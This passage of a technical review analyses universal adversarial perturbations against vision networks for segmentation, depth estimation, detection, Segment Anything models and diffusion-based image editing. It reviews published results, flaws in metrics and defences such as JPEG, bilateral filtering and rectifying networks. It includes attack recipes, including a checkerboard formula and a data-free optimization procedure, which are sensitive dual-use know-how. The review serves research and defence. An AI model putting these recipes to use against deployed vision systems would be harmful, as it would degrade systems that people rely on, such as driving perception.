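Mopuri and colleagues also compare their patterns with perturbations that Xie and colleagues had computed on the FCN networks and transferred to the DeepLab ones. They report that GD-UAP causes a larger drop even without data. On DL-RN101 it clearly does, with a loss of 18.5 points against 3.1. On DL-VGG the result depends on which clean score is used as the baseline. The transferred perturbations lowered mean IoU by 26.8 points, from Xie and colleagues' clean score of 70.72% to 43.96%, while GD-UAP lowered it by 25.2 points from Mopuri and colleagues' clean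 score of 62.10%. The comparison cannot show which attack is stronger, because only GD-UAP used the target network's weights.

It is fairer to compare GD-UAP with other universal patterns. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, had already made such patterns from training images, and found that their quality depended crucially on the number of images. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) reports patterns that reduced FCN-8s to a mean IoU of between 2.1% and 12.8% on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, depending on the perturbation limit. GD-UAP reduced FCN-8s only to 39.08% on Pascal VOC. The datasets differ, but the gap is so wide that having images probably made a large difference.

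More recent networks are also vulnerable to the data-free recipe. *PB-UAP* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares its universal attack with several others on Pascal VOC at a limit of 10, including one listed as "FFF", the usual abbreviation of Fast Feature Fool. The table gives mean IoU in percent.

| Network | Backbone | Clean | FFF | PB-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | MobileNet | 66.65 | 40.36 | 10.48 |
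| PSPNet | ResNet-50 | 71.58 | 49.98 | 16.54 |
| DeepLabv1 | MobileNet | 53.50 | 53.49 | 9.73 |
| DeepLabv1 | ResNet-50 | 58.90 | 58.90 | 14.25 |
| DeepLabv3+ | MobileNet | 70.62 | 48.74 | 12.19 |
| DeepLabv3+ | ResNet-50 | 71.37 | 51.47 | 18.77 |

FFF lowered the scores of PSPNet and DeepLabv3+ by 20 to 26 points, about as much as GD-UAP lowered those of the older VGG-based networks. It had no effect on DeepLabv1, but a failed run is a more likely explanation than real immunity to this one pattern. The other attacks that Song and colleagues tested lowered DeepLabv1's score by 18 to 30 points. DL-VGG, a DeepLabv1 network with a different backbone, lost about a point to random noise and 25 points to GD-UAP without data.

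PB-UAP itself left every network below 19%. It uses training images with their correct labels, pushes the network's output away from both the labels and the clean output, and changes the smooth, low-frequency content of the image. Song and colleagues argue that the low-frequency change is necessary because a segmentation network classifies each pixel partly from its surroundings, which can smooth over changes to fine detail. If they are right, a recipe that ignores the task will work on segmentation but will be weaker than it could be within the same perturbation limit. Their comparison cannot show whether they are right, because PB-UAP differs from FFF in its data as well as its objective, and FFF is the oldest data-free method.

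The newer data-free methods might do better, but their developers have concentrated on classifiers. Lee and colleagues evaluate PSP-UAP only on ImageNet, and *DarkSAM* (2024), which attacks the Segment Anything model, describes existing data-free universal attacks as designed for classification.

### Scoring a depth estimate

The depth networks estimate distance from a single photograph. Both are versions of Monodepth, which Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016) introduced in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*. Monodepth learns from pairs of images taken side by side. For each pixel of one image, it predicts the disparity, which is how far the same point is shifted in the other image. Depth then follows from

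depth = b × f / disparity,

where b is the distance between the two cameras and f is their focal length in pixels. Nearby points have a large disparity and distant points a small one.

Since Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014), in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, researchers have scored depth networks with several metrics at once, and *Pyramid Feature Attention Network for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2024) still uses much the same set:

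- The absolute relative error is the average of |predicted − true| / true. A point at 20 metres with a prediction of 24 has an error of 0.2.
- The squared relative error is the average of (predicted − true)² / true, which gives large errors much more weight.
- The root mean squared error (RMSE) also gives large errors more weight. It is in metres, and a second version uses the logarithm of the depth.
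- The share within 1.25 is the percentage of pixels for which the larger of predicted/true and true/predicted is below 1.25. For a point at 20 metres, the prediction has to be between 16 and 25.

The last metric runs from 0 to 100%, so it is the one for which Mopuri and colleagues calculate a GFR.

A universal perturbation suits attacks on depth estimation better than one computed for each image. *Monocular Depth Estimators* (2020) notes that image-specific attacks are less practical in the real world because they need the input image before they can produce the perturbation.

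### Two depth networks

Mopuri and colleagues attacked Monodepth-VGG and Monodepth-ResNet50, both trained on KITTI's driving scenes, and tested them on 697 images. The version of the attack that uses training images used 10,000 from KITTI. The clean scores are reliable because those for Monodepth-VGG exactly match the ones Godard and colleagues published, and *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) lists nearly the same values for the ResNet-50 version.

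| Network and pattern | Absolute relative error | Squared relative error | RMSE (m) | RMSE, log | Within 1.25 | GFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50**, clean | 0.133 | 1.148 | 5.549 | 0.230 | 82.9% | – |
| Random noise | 0.134 | 1.159 | 5.576 | 0.231 | 82.7% | 2% |
| Pattern alone | 0.201 | 1.810 | 6.603 | 0.352 | 68.8% | 21.3% |
| Noise as stand-in | 0.319 | 3.292 | 9.064 | 0.640 | 46.0% | 47.6% |
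| Training images | 0.380 | 10.278 | 10.976 | 0.402 | 70.8% | 24.3% |
| **VGG**, clean | 0.148 | 1.344 | 5.927 | 0.247 | 80.3% | – |
| Random noise | 0.149 | 1.353 | 5.949 | 0.248 | 80.0% | 0.4% |
| Pattern alone | 0.192 | 1.802 | 6.626 | 0.325 | 70.4% | 15.3% |
| Noise as stand-in | 0.212 | 2.073 | 6.994 | 0.364 | 65.8% | 22.7% |
| Training images | 0.355 | 9.612 | 10.592 | 0.390 | 71.4% | 21.3% |
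| **Average training depth** | 0.361 | 4.826 | 8.102 | 0.377 | 63.8% | – |

Adding random noise to the input has almost no effect on either depth network. GD-UAP's pattern, made with noise in place of training images, cut the share of pixels whose predicted depth was within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth from 82.9% to 46.0% on the ResNet-50 version and from 80.3% to 65.8% on the VGG version.

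The last row of the table gives the results for a baseline that ignores the photograph and always predicts the average depth in the training set. It is probably the same kind of baseline that Eigen and colleagues used, an average depth image with a separate value for each position. Such an image is a fair guess for driving scenes because the road at the bottom of the picture is nearly always close.

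Mopuri and colleagues' claim that the attacked networks do worse than this baseline holds for only some metrics. With noise as the stand-in, the ResNet-50 version does worse on three of the table's five metrics (RMSE, log RMSE and the share within 1.25), but its absolute and squared relative errors are lower than the baseline's.

Under the pattern made with noise, the VGG version still beats the average-depth baseline on every metric, but its lead on the share within 1.25 falls from 16.5 points to 2. The numbers cannot establish Mopuri and colleagues' conclusion that networks predicting continuous values are "equally susceptible" to universal attacks, because a GFR based on depth and a fooling rate based on labels measure different things.

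### Many wrong pixels, or a few very wrong ones

Whether training images help the attack on depth depends on the metric. On the ResNet-50 version, the attack raised the squared relative error to nine times its clean value with training images and to about three times with noise. But with noise it increased the share of pixels outside the 1.25 limit by 37 percentage points, compared with only 12 with training images.

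Mopuri and colleagues explain that the pattern made with training images changes the predicted depth at fewer pixels, but by much more. It often makes the network miss a nearby object completely and predict a very large depth in its place. The pattern made with noise causes moderate errors over more of the image.

Depth is b × f divided by disparity, so a few pixels with very small predicted disparities can dominate the average error. If b × f is 400, a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels. If the network misses the car and predicts a disparity of 5, the depth becomes 80 metres and the squared relative error is 70²/10 = 490. When this happens to one pixel in a hundred, it adds 4.9 to the average, over four times the network's clean error, but lowers the share of pixels within 1.25 by only one percentage point. If the network instead places 40 pixels in a hundred at 13 metres rather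 than 10, the average rises by only 0.36, while the share falls by 40 points. Godard and colleagues had already warned that metrics without a threshold are sensitive to mistakes at small disparities.

The logarithmic RMSE on the ResNet-50 version is an exception, since it was higher with noise (0.640) than with training images (0.402). A predicted depth of four times the true value and one of a quarter of the true value have equally large logarithmic errors, but their relative errors are 3 and 0.75. A high logarithmic error with a moderate relative error therefore suggests that the noise-based pattern makes many points look much too close, although Mopuri and colleagues do not report the direction of the errors.

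The GFR can also differ from the loss of accuracy. On the VGG version, the perturbations made with noise and with training images have almost the same GFR, 22.7% and 21.3%, but the first lowers the share of predictions within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth by 14.5 points and the second by only 8.9. Some of the changed predictions must have been wrong already or have moved closer to the truth.

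"Fooling" thus has no single meaning for a depth network, and changing the metric can reverse a ranking of attacks, which makes papers difficult to compare. *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020), for example, made a universal pattern from 17,913 KITTI images and scored untargeted attacks by RMSE, which favours attacks that cause a few huge errors. Classification has a milder version of the problem. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) notes that the ordinary fooling rate counts every changed label equally, however close the new label is to the old one.

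### Does the backbone decide how vulnerable a network is?

The segmentation networks rank in the same order of vulnerability as the classifiers they are built on. The table compares GD-UAP's fooling rates when it uses noise in place of real images.

| Backbone family | Classification | Segmentation | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet or CaffeNet | 87.0% | 86.6% | – |
| VGG | 63.1% (VGG-16) | 55.0% and 59.0% | 22.7% |
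| ResNet | 37.3% (ResNet-152) | 35.6% (ResNet-101) | 47.6% (ResNet-50) |

In both classification and segmentation, networks built on AlexNet or its close relative are the easiest to fool and those built on ResNet are the hardest. The order is the same when the search uses the pattern alone. The rates are also very similar, but partly by coincidence, because the classification rate counts changed labels while the segmentation rate measures overlap between regions.

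Depth estimation is an exception to this pattern, as the ResNet-50 version was easier to fool than the VGG version with all three kinds of input. With noise, its GFR was more than twice as high. Using ResNet-50 instead of a deeper ResNet does not explain this, since Liu, Ji and colleagues found the ResNet-50 classifier harder to fool than VGG-16.

One possible reason is that segmentation networks usually inherit their early weights, and perhaps some weaknesses, from an ImageNet classifier, whereas Godard and colleagues trained Monodepth from scratch on driving scenes. The architectures also match less closely than their names suggest. "Monodepth-VGG" has the same scores as Monodepth's standard network. Godard and colleagues based that network on DispNet, an earlier disparity network, and it uses a different activation function from ReLU. With only two depth networks, it is impossible to tell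 which of these differences matters.

The transfer tests of Xie and colleagues give separate evidence that the backbone matters in segmentation. Their image-specific perturbations for the VGG version of FCN lowered DL-VGG's mean IoU by 25.6 points, although the two networks have different designs. The same perturbations lowered DL-RN101's mean IoU by only 2.1 points, and perturbations from FCN-Alex lowered DL-VGG's by just 0.5. Segmentation networks with the same backbone therefore share many weaknesses, but these two probably also started from similar ImageNet weights. Training the same backbone from scratch for one network and from ImageNet weights for another would show how much of the effect comes from the architecture.

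## Whether one finished pattern works across tasks

In GD-UAP's tests on segmentation and depth estimation, each network was attacked with a pattern computed on that same network. A stricter test would add a pattern made on a classifier, unchanged, to the input of a network that segments images, detects objects or estimates depth. Mopuri and colleagues did not run this test. They claim only that a pattern transfers to other models "trained to perform the same underlying task", and all their transfer results are between classifiers.

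The test also raises a practical problem, because different tasks use images of different sizes. A pattern of 224 by 224 pixels covers about a tenth of a typical KITTI frame, which is 1242 by 375. To cover the whole frame, an attacker would have to stretch or repeat the pattern, so it would no longer be quite the same. Even on VGG-16, the network it was made for, Zhang's pattern worked much less well at other image sizes.

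### Attacks carried from one task to another

Researchers have transferred other kinds of perturbation between tasks, but used real images to make them. In 2017, Xie and colleagues distinguished transfer to a network with different training data, to a different architecture and to a different task. Their perturbations, each made for a single image, transferred strongly between networks with the same architecture. One object detector's score fell from 58.70% to 13.14% under perturbations made on a network with the same architecture but different training data.

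An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it. The usual score, mean average precision (mAP), rises when the detector finds more of the objects and falls when it draws false boxes.

*Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) comes closest to the strict test. It describes a universal pattern made on a VGG-16 classifier with 500 Pascal VOC photographs, then added to 64 test images for two detectors. YOLOv3, which detects everyday objects, missed a clearly visible horse and a television. DSFD, a face detector, missed a baby's face and reported faces on a table and on a girl's hands. These examples show that a pattern made on a classifier can disturb a detector. They don't show how often this happens or whether random noise would have caused similar mistakes.

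*Regional Homogeneity* (2019) reports a larger test, from segmentation to detection. The source was a DeepLabv3+ segmentation network, and the target was a Faster R-CNN detector with a different backbone. The detector scored 69.2 mAP on clean images, and the method's patterns lowered that score more than any of three attacks that compute a new perturbation for every image.

### Stripes and checkerboards

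The closest evidence for a data-free pattern comes from patterns that nobody optimized. Zhang tested horizontal stripes, vertical stripes and checkerboards, which require neither images nor a source network. For example, a full-strength checkerboard with squares s pixels wide has the value

δ(r, c) = ξ if ⌊r/s⌋ + ⌊c/s⌋ is even, and −ξ otherwise,

where r and c are a pixel's row and column, ξ is the perturbation limit and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Such a pattern fits an image of any size.

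Zhang first added the patterns to photographs for eight ImageNet classifiers. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, where the usual limit is 10. The results are accuracies under attack rather than fooling rates, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Pattern | Average accuracy of eight classifiers |
|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 67.3% |
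| Horizontal stripes | 35.9% |
| Vertical stripes | 32.3% |
| Checkerboard | 25.3% |

Random noise under the same limit left accuracy 42 points higher than the checkerboard did, so the strength of the perturbation cannot explain these results. The checkerboard's regular structure must matter, probably because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and a repeated shape triggers the same false response across the whole image. Huang and colleagues found that repeating a small patch strengthens an optimized pattern, which fits this explanation.

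The checkerboard's effect varied widely between classifiers. Accuracy was 2.3% on MobileNet-v2 and 3.1% on VGG-19, but 39.3% on a wide ResNet and 50.5% on SENet. Zhang also compared the checkerboard with an attack by Li, Guo and Chen, which trains a substitute network on a few images and then computes a separate perturbation for each photograph. Average accuracy under that attack was 31.2%. The checkerboard lowered accuracy further on average, but less on three of the eight networks.

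Removing fine detail from each photograph before adding the checkerboard lowered the average accuracy further, to 20.8%. But the total change differs between photographs, so this version is no longer a universal perturbation.

Zhang then attacked two detectors and two segmentation networks. The table gives average precision over a range of box-overlap thresholds for detection, and mean IoU for segmentation.

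| Network | Task | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 37.0% | 18.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | Detection | 37.9% | 18.0% |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | Segmentation | 63.7% | 26.9% |
| DeepLabv3, ResNet-101 | Segmentation | 67.4% | 20.3% |

The detectors lost about half their score and the segmentation networks about 60 to 70%. Detection scores fell most for small objects. On Faster R-CNN, the drop was 59% for small objects and 47% for large ones.

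The evidence is weaker here than for classifiers. The paper does not state which pattern or limit Zhang used on these four networks, or whether the image was filtered first, and it has no random-noise control. If the limit was again 25.5, the damage cannot be compared with GD-UAP's results at a limit of 10. All four networks are convolutional, and none estimates depth.

### Noise from computer graphics

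*Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) includes a random-noise control for detection. The paper uses two kinds of procedural noise, which a program generates from a formula with a few adjustable settings. Perlin noise looks like clouds or marble, and graphics artists use it for natural-looking textures. Gabor noise consists of many short bursts of waves.

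The researchers added 1,000 patterns of each kind to images for YOLOv3, without using the detector to design them. Three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the detector's mAP. Gabor noise did less damage on average, but at least one Gabor pattern reduced mAP to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. With random noise, mAP stayed around 0.34. The Perlin result is more useful, because an attacker could not find the best Gabor pattern without testing patterns on the detector or a similar one.

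*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) extends this approach with Simplex and Worley noise, and reports that they fool classifiers more often than Perlin noise does. Perlin noise is still used as a test attack, for example against the YOLOv5 detector in *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025).

### Is optimization necessary?

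An attacker who can accept a fairly visible pattern can do serious damage without optimizing it. Optimization matters more when the pattern has to be faint. At a limit of 10, PSP-UAP fools the same classifier architectures two to four times as often as Liu, Ji and colleagues' unoptimized texture.

Stripes and checkerboards show that one fixed pattern can disrupt several tasks. Because they are not fitted to any network, they don't show whether a pattern optimized against a classifier keeps its extra effectiveness on another task. Testing such a pattern on a segmentation network would require a checkerboard of the same strength as a control, because if both did equally well, optimizing against the classifier would have given no advantage on segmentation.

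### Large segmentation models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a large segmentation model that outlines whatever object the user indicates with a point or a box. SAM2 extends this to video and keeps a memory of earlier frames, and SAM3 also accepts a short phrase, such as the name of an object.

In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a universal pattern for SAM2 at a limit of 10. They also adapted DarkSAM, a universal attack designed for the first SAM, and ran it on SAM2 with the same settings. On three video datasets with point prompts, SAM2's mean IoU was 52 to 68% under DarkSAM and 34 to 42% under the new method. DarkSAM had removed 98% of the original SAM's score. The same attack method can therefore lose most of its strength between two generations of a model, even when both do nearly the same job.

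Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM3 in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. SAM3 has a detector that first decides whether the requested object is present, and their pattern lowers the detector's confidence. At a limit of 10, one pattern reduced SAM3's average score on still images from 81.65% to 2.49%. They computed the pattern on frames from one dataset, but it also worked on three others.

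Both patterns come from real video frames and from the SAM model under attack, so neither is data-free and neither tests transfer from a classifier. In 2025 the researchers called it unclear whether adversarial examples made for SAM2 would work on other segmentation frameworks. In 2026 they wrote that the SAM3 attack may not generalize to conventional segmentation models or even to SAM and SAM2. There is less reason to expect an attack to work on other models when it is designed closely around parts they lack.

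### A universal pattern against image editing

*Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* also applies a data-free method to a task far from classification, protecting pictures against unwanted editing. The owner adds the universal pattern to a picture before publishing it. If someone then asks an AI model to turn the dog in the picture into a cat, for example, the result should bear little relation to the original.

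The data-free version works on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, as follows:

1. Generate one target image, such as a tiger, from a text prompt.
2. Draw a jigsaw image and add the current pattern to it.
3. Give the model both images with the prompt for a tiger, and record the outputs of its cross-attention layers, where the text influences the picture.
4. Change the pattern to bring the two sets of outputs closer together, and clip it to a limit of 10.

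The loss in step 4 is

Σ_ℓ ‖CA_ℓ(x + δ, t) − CA_ℓ(x_target, t)‖₂²,

where x is the jigsaw, t the target prompt and CA_ℓ the cross-attention output at layer ℓ. The jigsaws follow TRM-UAP, but this loss matches the outputs to a target instead of driving activations as high as possible. The stand-in images have therefore spread to the new task, and the activation-saturation objective has not.

The full method replaces the jigsaws with 10,000 real pictures and adds a second term, which pushes the outputs for the protected picture away from those for the original. The researchers tested both versions on 500 generated pictures with two editing prompts each. In the table, "change in the edit" is how different the edits made with and without protection look, as measured by LPIPS. "Similarity to the original" compares the edited picture with the source picture using features from CLIP, a model that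 relates images to text. Good protection gives a high first number and a low second one.

| Pictures used in the search | Change in the edit | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 0.744 |
| 10 real pictures | 0.517 | 0.696 |
| 100 real pictures | 0.564 | 0.686 |
| Jigsaws only | 0.557 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 real pictures | 0.575 | 0.682 |
| 10,000 real pictures | 0.606 | 0.673 |

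On these measures, the data-free version protects about as well as the full method with 100 real pictures. It lowers the similarity to the original by 0.059, which is 83% of the 0.071 reduction from the full method with 10,000 pictures. The data-free version also lacks the second term. With 10,000 real pictures but without that term, the change in the edit was 0.585, so the lack of real pictures and the lack of the second term each account for roughly half of the gap on that measure.

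The data-free pattern loses more when it moves to another model. On InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows written instructions, it lowered the similarity by 0.058, about 72% of the full version's 0.081. Nearly all of that loss comes from the lack of real pictures. The paper gives conflicting data-free results for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, so the size of the loss on those models is uncertain.

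The researchers also tested one finished pattern on a related task, but only the version made with real pictures. They computed the pattern for editing a whole picture, then used it unchanged against inpainting, in which a model fills in a masked region. On FLUX, a transformer-based inpainting model, the pattern changed the result by 0.489, compared with 0.317 to 0.447 for three protections designed for inpainting. On the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, for which those three methods were designed, it scored 0.488 and came second. It sometimes failed when the masked region was very large or very small. This is evidence that a fixed pattern can work on two tasks, though both involve generating images.

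## What filters and robust training do to the fooling rate

All the fooling rates so far come from networks that receive the attacked image unaltered. A network's owner can defend it by filtering every image first, putting a trained repair stage in front of the network, or changing the network itself. Most of these defences lower accuracy on clean images.

### Filtering the image

Mopuri and colleagues tested common filters on GoogLeNet. Without a filter, it labels 69.74% of clean images correctly, and the GD-UAP pattern made with noise in place of training data changes its predicted label for 71.44% of images.

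JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each wave. The rounding steps are larger for finer waves and lower quality settings. If a wave has a strength of 42 and the step is 20, JPEG stores 40. If the perturbation raises the strength to 46, JPEG still stores 40 and the change disappears. If it raises the strength to 52, JPEG stores 60 and the change grows. At quality 50, the fooling rate falls to 41.84% and clean accuracy to 64.16%.

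Gaussian smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. Where the pattern alternates between 10 and −10, it averages to nearly zero, but the photograph's edges also blur. The fooling rate falls to 35.62%, and clean accuracy drops to 58.12%.

A bilateral filter also averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives little weight to those with a very different colour. The pattern can change the difference between two neighbouring pixels by at most 20, while the difference across an object's edge may be 100 or more. The filter can therefore smooth away much of the pattern and keep the edge. It reduces the fooling rate to 21.50%, the lowest of any filter for this pattern, with a clean accuracy of 60.28%.

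The table gives the fooling rate, in percent, of four patterns with each filter. The first three patterns are from GD-UAP and the last is from the 2016 method.

| Filter | Clean accuracy | Pattern alone | Noise as stand-in | Training images | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 | 78.5 |
| Ten crops | 70.94 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 66.6 | – |
| Rounding to 8 levels | 63.20 | 48.66 | 61.34 | 72.30 | 69.62 |
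| Rounding to 4 levels | 45.50 | 46.74 | 56.76 | 60.50 | 65.40 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 67.50 | 35.66 | 51.22 | 61.38 | 42.62 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 64.16 | 29.34 | 41.84 | 44.62 | 31.40 |
| Median smoothing | 51.78 | 35.08 | 46.98 | 43.96 | 37.02 |
| Gaussian smoothing | 58.12 | 25.80 | 35.62 | 32.66 | 32.78 |
| Bilateral smoothing | 60.28 | 17.06 | 21.50 | 22.34 | 22.74 |
| Image quilting | 51.30 | 30.76 | 36.12 | 34.80 | 25.84 |
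| Total-variation minimization | 50.50 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 26.22 |

Total-variation minimization finds a simpler image close to the original, and image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. Both severely lower accuracy on clean images unless the owner retrains the network on images processed the same way.

Rounding the pixel values helps least. Eight levels per colour are about 36 apart, so a change of 10 usually disappears but sometimes pushes a pixel to the next level and becomes a change of 36. Much of the pattern therefore survives when averaged over many pixels. Averaging the network's predictions over ten crops of the image is the only filter that raises clean accuracy, but the network has to run ten times.

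Smoothing also removes the advantage of having training images. Without a filter, the GD-UAP pattern made with training images beats the one made with noise by 12 points, but under Gaussian or median smoothing it is 3 points behind. Much of what the training images add may therefore be fine detail.

Mopuri and colleagues conclude that the patterns still change more than 45% of labels under most defences. But the pattern made with noise does so under five of the ten filters above, and the pattern made without any stand-in does so under only three.

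### Is the loss of accuracy worth it?

The loss of clean accuracy under the strong filters, which Mopuri and colleagues call unacceptable, could be acceptable if attacks are frequent enough. If the pattern changes correct and incorrect predictions equally often, and the fooling rate compares attacked and clean images after both are filtered, GoogLeNet's accuracy on attacked images is roughly 69.74% × (1 − 0.7144), or 20%, without a filter and 60.28% × (1 − 0.2150), or 47%, with the bilateral filter.

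The bilateral filter thus gains about 27 points on attacked images and loses 9.5 on clean ones, so it gives a net benefit only when more than about a quarter of images carry the pattern. The threshold is about the same for JPEG at quality 50 and is 40% for Gaussian smoothing. An owner who expects one attacked image in a thousand would do better without any of the three.

### JPEG on other networks

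Mopuri and colleagues repeated the JPEG and bilateral tests on all six of their networks, using each network's own pattern made with noise. The accuracy losses in this table are percentages of the original accuracy, so GoogLeNet's 8% is a drop of 5.6 percentage points.

| Network | Fooling rate, no filter | JPEG, quality 50 | Accuracy loss | Bilateral | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 87.1% | 72.1% | 5.2% | 34.8% | 15.2% |
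| VGG-F | 91.8% | 77.5% | 0.5% | 34.8% | 18.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 71.4% | 41.8% | 8% | 21.5% | 13.5% |
| VGG-16 | 63.1% | 49.2% | 2.6% | 35.8% | 14.7% |
| VGG-19 | 64.7% | 64.7% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 14.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 37.3% | 37.3% | 4.7% | 25.4% | 9.7% |

The fooling rates reported for VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are the same with and without JPEG compression, probably because of a copying error. JPEG lowered both networks' clean accuracy, so it did change some predicted labels. It also cut the fooling rate by 14 points on VGG-16, which has nearly the same design as VGG-19.

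Some evidence points the other way for ResNet-152. *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (Borkar, Heide and Karam, 2019) measured accuracy on a set of images, half of which carried a 2016-style pattern, and divided it by accuracy on clean images. For ResNet-152, the result was 67.0% both with and without JPEG. This measure can hide a benefit, because a loss on the clean half can cancel a gain on the attacked half. JPEG may therefore help ResNet-152 only a little against some patterns, but two exact ties in the fooling rate remain unlikely.

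Later results make an error more likely still. Lee and colleagues applied JPEG to images carrying patterns made on ResNet-152:

| Target | PSP-UAP, no filter | PSP-UAP, JPEG | TRM-UAP, no filter | TRM-UAP, JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (white-box) | 85.65% | 58.61% | 67.46% | 39.94% |
| VGG-16 | 88.59% | 73.62% | 77.20% | 58.38% |
| VGG-19 | 87.35% | 69.41% | 73.30% | 53.86% |
| GoogLeNet | 76.00% | 62.00% | 57.54% | 45.44% |
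| AlexNet | 58.82% | 56.74% | 53.56% | 53.57% |

JPEG compression lowered both methods' fooling rates on ResNet-152 itself by 27 percentage points, more than on any other target. PSP-UAP still changed well over half the predicted labels on every network.

JPEG compression made almost no difference to the fooling rate on AlexNet. AlexNet's large first-layer filters may average out fine detail. If so, a pattern from another network can fool it only through coarser structure, which JPEG preserves.

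### A network that repairs the image

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a small network to remove universal patterns specifically, whereas a filter treats all fine detail alike. Their Perturbation Rectifying Network (PRN) takes an image and produces a corrected image of the same size for the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. They trained the PRN on both clean and attacked images, aiming for the classifier to give each corrected image the label it gave the clean original.

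The training needs many patterns, and the 2016 method makes each one slowly, so Akhtar and colleagues made 20 training patterns for each network under the usual limit and mixed them at random to bring the total to 250. A separate detector uses what the PRN removed from an image to detect whether the image carried a pattern. If it detects none, the classifier uses the original image, which avoids needless changes to clean images.

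On GoogLeNet, the detector was right for 98.5% of images, and the full defence kept 96.4% of clean accuracy when half of the images carried new patterns from the 2016 method. The second figure overstates the protection because it also counts the clean images. Borkar and colleagues found that GoogLeNet with no defence scored 69.1% on the same kind of measure.

Mopuri and colleagues then tested the PRN on GD-UAP patterns, which it had not been trained on. GoogLeNet's accuracy on clean images was 68.90%, less than a percentage point below normal.

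| Pattern | No defence | With the PRN |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 method | 78.5% | 21.35% |
| GD-UAP, pattern alone | 58.62% | 31.34% |
| GD-UAP, noise as stand-in | 71.44% | 46.60% |
| GD-UAP, training images | 83.54% | 52.50% |

The PRN removes almost three-quarters of the 2016 pattern's effect but only about a third of the effect of the GD-UAP pattern made with noise. This difference comes from how each method searches for a pattern, not from the lack of data, since the GD-UAP pattern made with training images also gets past the defence. The PRN is trained on mixtures of 20 patterns from one method, which are all of the same kind, so it doesn't learn to recognize other kinds.

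### Repairing activations instead of pixels

A defence trained on one kind of pattern can still work on others. Borkar and colleagues also trained theirs on 2016-style patterns, but it corrects activations inside the network. They start from a limit on how much a pattern can disturb one filter:

largest change in the filter's output ≤ ξ × (sum of the absolute values of its weights),

where ξ is the perturbation limit. With weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 1, the sum is 2, so a pattern limited to 10 can change the output by at most 20. It does so when its three values are 10, −10 and 10. Filters with large weights are therefore the most exposed.

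To check this, they undid the pattern's effect on the more vulnerable half of the first-layer filters. On CaffeNet, this raised accuracy under the 2016 attack from 10% to 56%, close to the 58% on clean images. Their defence approximates this with small trained units that correct the more vulnerable half of the activations in up to six layers.

The table gives accuracy, as a percentage of clean accuracy, when half the images carry a pattern. Feature denoising combines adversarial training (training on attacked images) with averaging steps between the network's layers.

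| Defence | CaffeNet: 2016 method | CaffeNet: Fast Feature Fool | ResNet-152: 2016 method | ResNet-152: GD-UAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 72.6 |
| PRN | 93.6 | 72.9 | 83.4 | 77.7 |
| Adversarial training | – | – | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Feature denoising | – | – | 81.9 | 81.3 |
| Corrected activations | 97.6 | 94.1 | 98.2 | 91.4 |

On CaffeNet, the PRN scores 20.7 points lower against GD-UAP, the data-free pattern, than against the 2016 patterns, while corrected activations lose only 3.5 points. On ResNet-152, the two defences lose similar amounts, 5.7 and 6.8 points, but corrected activations still score 13.7 points higher than the PRN against GD-UAP. Corrected activations probably remain effective on both networks partly because different patterns disturb many of the same filters, even when the patterns look different.

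### Networks that amplify less

An owner can also choose a network that magnifies small changes less. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper limit on how much a network can magnify a change. If four layers each have a constant of 3, the limit is 81. Replacing the first two with a stage whose constant is 1 lowers it to 9. GD-UAP relies on disturbances that grow from layer to layer, so a lower limit should weaken the attack.

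The hybrid network that Mopuri and colleagues tested starts with a stage of this kind, the scattering transform. It applies fixed wave-shaped filters, keeps the size of each response and averages it over a small area. The hybrid classifies about as accurately as ResNet-18 and VGG-13, so this defence need not lower clean accuracy. The table compares its fooling rates with those of an ordinary network attacked with the same patterns.

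| Source | Search input | Hybrid | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | Pattern alone | 28.91% | 35.08% (ResNet-18) |
| VGG-13 | Noise | 30.96% | 39.14% (ResNet-18) |
| VGG-13 | Training images | 33.90% | 43.92% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-18 | Pattern alone | 25.30% | 37.82% (VGG-13) |
| ResNet-18 | Noise | 27.82% | 44.70% (VGG-13) |
| ResNet-18 | Training images | 39.36% | 60.86% (VGG-13) |

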